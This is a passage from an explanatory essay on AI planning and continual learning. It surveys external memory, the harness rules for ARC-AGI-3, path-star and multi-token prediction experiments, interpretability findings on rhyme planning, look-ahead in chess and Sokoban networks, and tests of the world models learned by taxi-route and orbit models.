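The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents the case for external memory and then questions it. An overhang is an ability that existing resources could support if developers found one missing piece. The essay argues that language models already have two memories that surpass any person's: the knowledge in their weights, and a context window that can hold hundreds of pages. But they have no way to transfer information from the window to the weights. The essay compares them to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old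 memories and can follow a conversation but rely on diaries and whiteboards because they can't form new memories.

The harness, which is the software around the model, serves as its external memory. It retrieves documents, loads instruction files at the start of a session and summarises a history that has grown too long. Developers can also train a model to do some of this itself. With a method called Context-Folding, an agent branches off to handle a subtask and then keeps only a short summary of it, so it needs about a tenth as much active context. As the essay points out, engineers built aeroplanes without working out how to flap wings, so perhaps these methods are enough even if they don't work the way human memory does.

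Some doubts about this view are practical. Computing power and memory limit the size of a context window, and it is hard to find the right item among millions of tokens. Errors also accumulate when a system summarises its own summaries. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task models can complete, allowed up to 8 million tokens per task, which is 40 times the 200,000-token window of Claude Opus 4.5. If a system made 40 successive summaries and each preserved a given fact with probability 0.98, the last summary would still contain the fact only about 45% of the time. Saving the fact in a file can avoid this repeated rewriting, but only if the model identifies it as worth saving at the time and later searches for it.

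The essay's deeper doubt is that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas new weights could create concepts it lacks. The alternating coin is a very simple case. The claim is hard to test on a large model because nobody can list the concepts it has. A reader's comment below the essay suggests instead that in-context learning is weak because the long texts in training data are mostly books and documents, which seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. If so, the remedy might be better data, or reinforcement learning on tasks where a high reward requires this kind of learning, with no need for new concepts in the weights.

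In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen suggests that notes and retrieval might be enough if developers also distilled the results into the model, which means training it to respond without the notes as it would with them. He thinks cost and technical difficulty are often what prevent this. But he also suggests that the sharp boundary between context and weights might have to be removed, since animals have no such boundary between fast and slow learning. He adds that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal. A language model may learn a new field of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician does and still find something new in it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem.

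Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further and argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning in Patel's sense doesn't matter for the path that AI is on. An article in *Transformer* quotes him as saying that scaling up will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it". In the same article, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a major change to the algorithms, but thinks it is only three to five big papers away.

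### What counts as part of the model

In its rules for ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation objects that when software supplies a capacity, the intelligence may come from the people who wrote the software. Detailed human instructions or a hand-picked set of tools can raise a model's score on the benchmark's games without making it better at anything else. Noqta reports that in one of the foundation's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another when it used software tuned to particular public games.

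A test can also go wrong by removing something a model normally has. The foundation's original harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only the moves and brief notes about them, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects that the company trains its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets long. Enabling both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The objection is fair, because a model that learned to work with these supports is outside its training distribution without them, for reasons unrelated to the games. People who take the test can also remember their reasoning from the previous move.

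In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every user of a company's API, the interface through which other programs call the model. Companies will then use different settings, which he concedes may make comparisons uneven, but he accepts this if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

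Chollet's distinction is about what the software is for, so it doesn't settle whether saved reasoning is part of the model. It does make it harder for engineers to smuggle in knowledge of a specific task, because those who write a summariser for all their customers are unlikely to include the rules of a particular puzzle game. They could still build in a good deal of general skill. For example, the distinction would seem to allow a setting that made any model list several hypotheses and test each in turn, even though the engineers devised that strategy.

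*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two kinds of score that ARC Prize now publishes. One comes from a standard harness that gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward, so even the strictest condition includes some written memory. The other comes from a harness that uses the context-management features designed by the model's own developer. When Astra could also run code, ARC Prize counted the result as the combined performance of model and tools, because its human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Astra wrote its own search algorithms and planners, including a maze solver to which it later added combat rules and moving patrols. The planning took place partly outside the network, but no person had written the planner, so the objection that the software smuggles in human planning is much weaker here.

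A researcher could estimate how much a harness contributes by testing it unchanged on unrelated tasks and by running it with a weaker model. If the weaker model did almost as well, the harness would probably account for most of the performance.

### Where the two camps part

The disagreements are about five questions, and people don't always take the same side on all of them. Patel, for example, wants models to update their weights as they learn but doesn't particularly object to the transformer.

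1. Does training on the next token teach a model to plan? LeCun thinks that predicting text is a poor way to learn what actions lead to. The reply is that a model often has to represent what comes later in order to predict what comes next, and that reinforcement learning then favours the plans that work.

2. Does fixed depth limit reasoning? A chain of thought eases the limit on what a transformer can calculate in one pass. It is less clear how often a model can write down the intermediate results it needs, and whether looping through the layers would do the job better.

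3. Is memory outside the network good enough? Files and summaries can hold almost anything, but the model has to choose what to save, find it again and apply it to a case that may look different. Dorovatas and colleagues doubt that a record of particular cases will transfer well. Supporters of written memory expect models to get better at writing general lessons.

4. Does lasting learning require new weights? Sutton and Patel think so, while Amodei and Lambert think that AI can get most of the way without it. Much depends on whether a frozen model's notes help it with tasks unlike those it wrote them for, or only when a task more or less repeats itself.

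5. Are the test problems new to the models? A high score on a supposedly unfamiliar task could reflect planning and learning, or it could reflect training on thousands of similar tasks. The designers of a benchmark can keep its questions secret, but they can't stop a developer from generating practice problems in the same format.

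## Whether predicting the next token teaches a model to plan

Critics of next-token prediction make two objections, often without distinguishing them. The first is that a model can't plan if it produces its answer one token at a time. The second is that training on the next token doesn't teach planning, even to a network capable of it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguished the two objections and built a small puzzle to test the second.

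The objection about producing text is the weaker one. For any prompt p and answer r₁, …, r_n, the chain rule of probability gives

P(r₁, …, r_n | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(r_n | p, r₁, …, r_{n−1})

A model with the right probability for every next token would write the same novels, equally often, as a novelist who works out the whole plot before writing a word. Its choice of first word would have to take the ending into account, which is possible even though it writes the words in order. This equivalence leaves open how hard the probabilities are to learn. LeCun's calculation about compounding errors also concerns writing rather than learning, and it assumes that the model is nearly always right about the next token. Software that checks the output and backtracks could correct such a model's errors, but it could not help a model that never learned to make the right first move.

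### A puzzle with one hard step

In the puzzle, called path-star, d arms of equal length leave a central node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order and names the centre and the end of one arm, which is the goal. The model must write out the path from the centre to the goal. With d = 5 and four nodes on each arm, there are 20 edges. Suppose the centre is 7, the goal is 15 and the correct path is 7, 31, 4, 88, 15. Five edges leave the centre, but the path can be traced back from the goal without any choices, because only one edge leads into 15 (from 88), only one leads into 88, and so on back to 31.

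Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs using teacher forcing, the standard method, in which the model predicts each token of a known answer while it sees the correct tokens before it. Leaving out the centre, which the prompt gives away, the loss for this example is

L = −log P(31 | p, 7) − log P(4 | p, 7, 31) − log P(88 | p, 7, 31, 4) − log P(15 | p, 7, 31, 4, 88)

The last three terms are easy to reduce. A model that sees 31 can find the edge that starts with 31 and copy the node at its other end, without looking at the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its coach. Once the model has learned this trick, it can learn about the goal only from the first term. To get that term right, it must trace the whole arm backwards internally, and it gets no training signal for tracing part of the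 way. If each of l steps could be any of C operations, there are C^l possible procedures, and nearly all of them score no better than guessing.

A small transformer trained from scratch found the right path on 19.1% of new graphs of the same kind, and GPT-2 Large, pretrained on ordinary text, did so on 19.4%. Choosing at random among the five arms would give 20%, and with d arms the models generally scored about 1/d. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time. When they supplied the correct first node, a small transformer nearly always finished the path, even on arms of length 40, so compounding errors did not explain the failures.

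The architecture didn't cause the failure either. The same small transformer scored 100% when it had to write the path backwards from the goal. Mamba, a network design without attention, scored 20.2% forwards and 99.1% backwards. The experiment is good evidence against one way of training, but it gives no reason to replace the transformer.

### Training objectives that look further ahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried to prevent the cheat by replacing the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. With this "teacherless" training, GPT-2 Large solved 99.0% of the five-arm graphs. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards. But removing the shortcut also removes the easy part of the task, and many models then fail to learn the task. The small transformer and Mamba, both trained from scratch,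 scored 0%, and so did GPT-2 Large when there were 20 arms.

A milder remedy keeps the correct earlier tokens but asks for more than one token ahead. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a transformer n output modules, which predict the next n tokens at once from the same internal state. The loss is

L_n = −Σ_t Σ_{i=1}^{n} log P(x_{t+i} | x_1, …, x_t)

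"Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction" argues that training a model to predict several tokens at once makes it give more weight to choices that matter. If one token determines how the text continues, the tokens after it are also hard to predict before it appears, so several terms of the loss depend on that one choice. By the paper's count, such a token gets a weight of n(n + 1)/2 and an unimportant one a weight of n, where n is the number of tokens predicted at once. When n is 4, the weights are 10 and 4.

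A model with 13 billion weights trained to predict several tokens at once solved 12% more problems on one set of short programming tasks and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model. The smallest models did worse when trained this way. Results on ordinary language were mixed. Models that predicted two tokens at once did better than next-token models on school mathematics after 200 billion training tokens, but worse after 500 billion. Small models that had learned polynomial arithmetic on expressions with up to five operations did better on longer expressions than they had trained on if they had learned to predict several tokens at once. This helped more than tripling their size, but their accuracy on the longer expressions remained low.

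Multi-token prediction doesn't reliably solve path-star. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success on planning tasks, but it analyses the solution only for a graph with two arms. On a graph with five arms of length five, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that multi-token prediction models with four output modules failed. A model that learned the order of later tokens instead of their exact positions got every path right. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% on all the graphs it tested, using a transformer that learns to predict its own next internal state. This resembles LeCun's proposal to predict abstract representations, but it keeps the transformer.

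Diffusion language models, which fill in a blanked-out answer over several passes and not necessarily from left to right, can also find the path. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), several of them reached close to perfect accuracy with five arms, though their training was unstable. Left-to-right models stayed at about 20%.

### Smaller changes that also work

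Other researchers have since trained models to solve the puzzle with ordinary next-token prediction, which weakens the case that the objective alone caused the earlier failures. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained tiny transformers either on arms of various lengths or with prompts that named a random node on the correct arm instead of always naming its end. Either change let some models learn the task, although the copying trick was still available. The changes seem to help by supplying easier cases, since a model can learn to trace back one edge on a short arm and then repeat that step on a longer one. In the original puzzle, every arm has the same length, so the model has to learn the whole procedure at once.

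None of Frydenlund's methods scaled well to larger graphs. Frydenlund also doubts that the puzzle tests planning at all, since following a single chain of edges backwards involves no choices. Under the definition used here, the puzzle does test planning, because the model has to represent where the arm ends to choose its first step. But this is a narrow kind of planning, because a model that works backwards from the end of the arm has no alternatives to compare.

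A model can also solve the puzzle if it has learned the graph in its weights. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on one fixed graph of up to 50,000 nodes. The training data contained every edge, in both directions, and the correct first step for 75% of the arms. Given the end of one of the remaining arms, the transformer chose the correct first step with up to 100% accuracy, even though the training data never included that path from start to finish.

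It could do this because of how it stored the edges. If it had kept them as a list, it would still have had to trace back through up to ten of them. Instead, training gave the nodes of each arm similar lists of numbers. Writing Φ(v) for the numbers that represent node v, the first step is roughly

the neighbour v of the centre with the largest Φ(v) · Φ(goal)

which takes one comparison instead of a chain of lookups. The same arrangement appeared when the model had learned only single edges and no paths, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why.

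This result bears on whether lasting learning requires changing a model's weights. Training on separate facts can evidently organise them so that a later question takes much less reasoning to answer, and a file of notes may not offer this advantage. But the model had trained on every edge of the test graph. A model facing an unfamiliar problem is like one given a new graph in its prompt, without any training on that graph's edges.

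### How far larger models can look ahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledged that they hadn't tested very large models. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) partly filled this gap in *The Depth Ceiling*. They asked only for the first node on the correct arm, allowed no written working, and used arms of a single length in each training run. A tiny transformer learned arms of three nodes but failed at four, the length in the original five-arm experiment. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five but failed at six. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt with examples but not fine-tune, reached seven. These figures are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms.

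The larger models coped easily with more arms but gained surprisingly little depth, only a few steps. They could also carry out more steps than they could discover. A strategy learned on shorter arms still worked to some extent on arms of eight nodes, although models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps in a single pass after training on a mixture of easy and hard cases, so the limit on depth isn't simply a limit on what the network can compute.

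Writing the steps down helped much more. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to trace the path backwards in a chain of thought, it solved graphs requiring 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

### Preparing now for later tokens

Training a model to predict the next token can also teach it to prepare for later ones. The loss adds up the errors on all tokens, and an error on the fiftieth can change what the network learns to compute at the tenth, because the fiftieth prediction uses that computation through attention. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) studied how much this matters. They distinguish "pre-caching", in which a model computes something now because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", in which the computation that best predicts the next token also happens to help with later ones.

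To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models, blocking the part of each update that would change earlier computations for the sake of later tokens. If θ_i stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, and ℓ_j for the loss at position j, ordinary training follows the sum of the gradients

∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j for all i ≤ j

and myopic training keeps only those with i = j. A myopic model can still use earlier computations, but it has no incentive to prepare them. How much worse it does than an ordinary model is therefore a measure of pre-caching.

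In one invented task, the model sometimes had to output the sum of a sine function applied to each of the last ten numbers, which is much easier if it has computed each sine as the number came in. Ordinary models computed the sines in advance even when they needed the sum only 1% of the time, whereas myopic models did little better than always answering zero. Similarly, a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers with 99% accuracy after ordinary training but only 26% after myopic training.

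On ordinary text, the same network had only a slightly lower loss after ordinary training (3.28) than after myopic training (3.40). A version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model thus got about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text without preparing anything for later, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In the Pythia family, however, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, from 70 million weights to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. Models of late 2026 are far larger, so pre-caching may well matter more in them, but the trend is not a reliable basis for estimating how much more. The Pythia runs also used passages of only 64 tokens, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

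Pre-caching isn't quite planning, because computing something for later use, such as a sine, doesn't affect what the model outputs now. Path-star demands more, because the current token has to depend on later ones. Researchers have found this kind of dependence inside language models trained on ordinary text, as in the rhyming couplet. How far ahead models look seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on a path-finding task represented a good deal about distant nodes, whether they had learned to predict one token or several. On another task, they represented mainly the next few tokens. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that the activations of a model writing a chain of thought could generally be used to predict only the next two tokens well.

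### Rewards for whole answers

In the reinforcement learning that follows next-token training, the model sees no correct answer, and the reward R for its own whole answer scales the update to every token:

change in weights ∝ R × Σ_i ∇ log P(r_i | p, r_1, …, r_{i−1})

This removes the copying trick, since a model that takes the wrong arm gets no reward for following it. But it wouldn't necessarily teach the model to find the right arm. The model would learn from the reward only whether its first step was correct, which is no more than it would learn from seeing the correct first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large on the first node alone, and it scored 18.9%. A model that has to answer immediately would probably fail with rewards too.

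A model can learn to plan more easily if it may write down its working, because it can build on something it already does occasionally and doesn't have to discover a long calculation inside a single pass. Suppose that 1% of its attempts trace the path back from the goal and always succeed, while the rest guess and succeed 20% of the time. If the developer trains the model on only the successful attempts, tracing back makes up about 5% of the new training data. Each further round multiplies the odds of tracing back by five, so its share rises to 20%, 56% and then 86%.

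*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) derives the same kind of shift mathematically for another task, determining whether a list contains an even or odd number of minus ones. The model starts with a mixture of short guesses and long worked answers. The first round of reward training is equivalent to ordinary next-token training on a mixture with more worked answers. Xu and colleagues' 20-step result suggests that path-star would be easy once a model writes its steps in the right order, but they supplied those steps instead of having the model learn them from rewards.

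The toy failures are therefore poor evidence that a large reasoning model can't plan. They do show why it may need to write out its working, and why its earlier training matters. If none of the model's attempts traces the path backwards, the reward can't reinforce that method. Training text is full of worked solutions, so the model will probably try familiar methods, but a really new problem may need one that it almost never tries.

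Rewards are also harder to give when no program can check the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that next-token training on novels would teach a model to invent arbitrary twists and then contrive explanations for them, but they didn't test this. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied simplified creative tasks, such as finding new connections in an abstract network of facts. They found that next-token training led models to memorise too much, while teacherless training and diffusion gave more varied and original output. A developer could still reward a whole story according to readers' ratings, which would penalise a contrived ending. But a rating gives much less information than a checked path about which early choice was wrong.

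## What researchers have found inside networks that plan

Training experiments show which methods can teach planning. To find out whether a trained model plans, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a future step from these activations. But the network may not use the information a probe finds, so better experiments also edit the representation and check whether the future step and the steps leading up to it change. As a control, an edit of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect.

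Hanna and Ameisen ran this test on sentences like the one about the accountant, using five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" where the noun required it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". They then looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that each stand for roughly one concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared. Setting such features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. The same edits barely affected sentences that needed "a", probably because the models write "a" by default, without planning.

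### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

An article comes just one word before its noun, so this is a very short plan. The best-known evidence for a longer one comes from a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, and used it to trace how the model arrived at the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

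The researchers then suppressed both words' features and injected a feature for "green", trying each token position in turn. The edit changed the final word only when they made it at the newline. The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line, because they activated features that usually precede comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to "habit" to suit it.

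They also injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but leads naturally to its last word. This meets both parts of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. However, the 70% measures how often the model follows an implanted plan, which may differ from how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether their tool missed such features in the other poems or the model hadn't planned.

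In May 2026, Anthropic repeated the test on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. At the newline, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at the newline. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

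The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). The test also used only one couplet, which Anthropic had published in March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. Memory of the published line could explain why the model represented "rabbit" internally, but not why the edit produced "mouse".

### Many other models look back for the rhyme

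Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over many lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and made the edit

h ← h + 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

where h is the activation at the last word of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed at all. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and now wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

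To check whether the earlier words in a couplet's second line set up the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the ending. In the unedited couplets, every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, and the rates for the new rhyme in edited couplets were similar. They conclude that all models with at least 1 billion weights plan in this way.

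That may be too strong, because the edit at the last word changes the sound that the next line has to match. It would also change the ending if the model improvised and looked back for the sound only when it reached the rhyme. An edit at the newline is a better test of whether the model has planned the rhyme, and Maar and colleagues found that this edit had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

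Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found much the same in models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the newline. They then replaced the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of lines, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never switched, so only Gemma used the information at the newline, even though all three models had it. Llama is more than twice Gemma's size, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

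The result is even clearer for very small models. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) replaced the whole state of Gemma 2 2B at the newline, in every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit, a difference that could easily be chance. In a related test, Jacopin injected a word's features at the newline. The injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme at the end did not change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out". Jacopin thinks this limits how widely the Claude result applies but does not refute it.

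Hanna and Ameisen traced what Qwen3 models do instead. The models begin the second line of a couplet with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending cause the network to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with. Editing the sound features changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the 8- and 14-billion-weight models, but the words the models wrote under the edit did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The edit was still active during this comparison, so the models may have been able to find a rhyme whatever came before it, and the test could have missed a modest amount of preparation. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers found features for a particular word a little early, such as "night" before "in the night".

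Only some transformers trained on text therefore seem to learn to plan a whole line ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model may first exhaust simpler ways of reducing its loss. A model can usually rhyme without planning, because English has many rhyming words for most sounds and the model can pick one that fits at the last moment.

### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

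Improvisation works less well in games, where a good move can look bad until you see what follows. Researchers have studied networks that each learned a single game, and the results show that a network can learn to look ahead internally, without an external search program. These networks were not language models, so the results don't show that a language model does the same.

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network alone. It is a transformer with 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares like a token. It chooses a move in one pass and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers selected 22,500 that this network solved and a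 weaker one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on the square h4.

They changed each position slightly, in a way that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they copied the activations for one square at a time from the changed position into Leela's run on the original. The square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) was unusually important for choosing the first move. Replacing its activation in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the change to the position averaged 0.55.

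Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's through a single number among about 1.5 million attention values. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting that number to zero was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

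This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that probably required it, and followed only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs of information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several alternative lines, though both varied a good deal with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network's learned preferences can also override look-ahead when it chooses a move. Leela also had an advantage that most networks lack, because it learned from the results of an earlier version's searches, which were in a sense already the product of planning.

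Sokoban is a case without such examples. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls, and pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game through rewards, with no built-in model of it. Its network is recurrent and runs its layers three times before each move.

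For every square, a probe of the agent's network could predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and the agent sometimes dropped one that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan.

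To test whether these representations affect the agent's behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations for squares on the short route to represent that the agent would never step there, and the activations for squares at the start of the long route to represent moving along it. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28% to 34% after random edits. Similar edits to the route for pushing a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% after random edits.

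Bush and colleagues also show the agent forming plans in kinds of level it had not trained on, with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear. They give examples but no success rates, though this is still the closest any of these studies comes to showing internal planning on unfamiliar problems. They also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, so recurrence doesn't seem to be essential.

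### Good directions without a map

The quality of a plan depends on how well the model predicts the effects of its actions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with taxi routes through Manhattan. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on routes written as sequences of turns, each route with a starting point and a destination. A model trained on shortest routes reached its destination 99% of the time. When the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, as if the driver had met a closed road, the success rate fell to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%.

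If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, a route of 35 turns has about a 70% chance of containing none. If the test routes were about that long, the model failed nearly every time it had to leave its intended route, whereas a person with a street map would find another way.

A model trained on random walks through the city did much better, and still reached its destination 74% of the time when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns. But the map they drew from its routes contained many streets that don't exist, and they concluded that this model too was far from having learned the real map.

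Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagree about the random-walk model. They looked inside it and found representations of nearly all of Manhattan's intersections and most of the streets between them. To test whether the model used these, they edited its position with

h ← h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

where u_X stands for the taxi's actual intersection and u_T for another one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of trials when they used a random intersection.

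They trace the failures to how the model tracks its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns. On a long and unusual journey, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another one can take over. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection but is impossible at the taxi's actual location. When the researchers reinforced the correct position after every turn, success on a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. So the map was in the weights, and part of the trouble was working memory, the running record of where the taxi was. Working memory can't be the whole explanation, because more than a quarter of the journeys still failed.

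Their comparison of training data matters more for transfer. The table gives their results for three models, a smaller one followed by two with the same 48-layer design.

| Routes in training | Intersections a probe could identify reliably | Streets a probe could follow correctly | Typical error when steering the model's sense of direction | Success when forced off course on three turns in four |
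|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with noise | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |

All three models represented the direction of the destination and used it to choose their turns, which is a simple form of planning. Only the model trained on random walks also had a good map of the streets. Vafa and colleagues' criticism therefore seems right for the models trained on shortest routes but too harsh for the random-walk model. A network can represent the direction of its destination and do very well on familiar journeys without representing the streets well enough to recover from a detour.

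The difference between the two large models also suggests that the transformer was not the obstacle. Random walks often show what happens after a wrong turn, while shortest routes rarely do. The training objective had some effect too. One of the smaller random-walk models also learned to predict its own next internal state, a method that had solved path-star. It scored 94.8% on the streets, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training. That result fits LeCun's case for predicting abstract states, but the model's success rate on detours was hardly better, at 78.5% compared with 77.5%.

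### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and several of the same colleagues then asked whether a model that predicts well has learned a law it can use elsewhere. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets. The question was whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model doesn't need this law to continue an orbit. It could recognise from the earlier positions which ellipse the planet is on, and follow the curve.

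To distinguish the two, the researchers used an "inductive bias probe". They give a trained model a few examples from a new task and see how it extends them. Because a few examples can always be extended in many ways, how the model extends them shows what it has learned to treat as similar. A model that had learned Newton's law should predict other forces correctly after seeing only a few, but the orbit model did not. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the law did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, although the predicted orbits were highly accurate.

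The same probe gave a similar result for the board game Othello, where models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. Two boards can differ greatly and still allow the same moves, so a model that treats them as alike may do badly on a new task that depends on the whole board. But Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in their random-walk model, alongside an accurate map. The grouping even helped that model, because its next turn was still possible when it confused two intersections with the same legal turns. A model that groups positions by legal moves may therefore still have a fuller representation.

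*From Kepler to Newton* looks for the cause of the orbit model's failure in its inductive biases, the kinds of pattern a network tends to favour when several fit the data. A different training set-up might favour the law of gravity, so the result is a poor argument against transformers in general. The test may also be rather demanding, since Kepler himself worked out the ellipses from observations of the planets but never found the law of gravity that explains them.

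Vafa and colleagues report that models that do better on the probe also do better when researchers train them further on new tasks that depend on the same underlying rules. Even near-perfect success on familiar problems is a much weaker guide to how a model will do on new ones. A large language model, unlike a small model trained only on orbits, was trained on many descriptions of Newton's law. But we can't tell from its accuracy on physics exercises whether it will use the law on a problem that doesn't look like one.

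## How far fixed depth limits reasoning, and what recurrence adds

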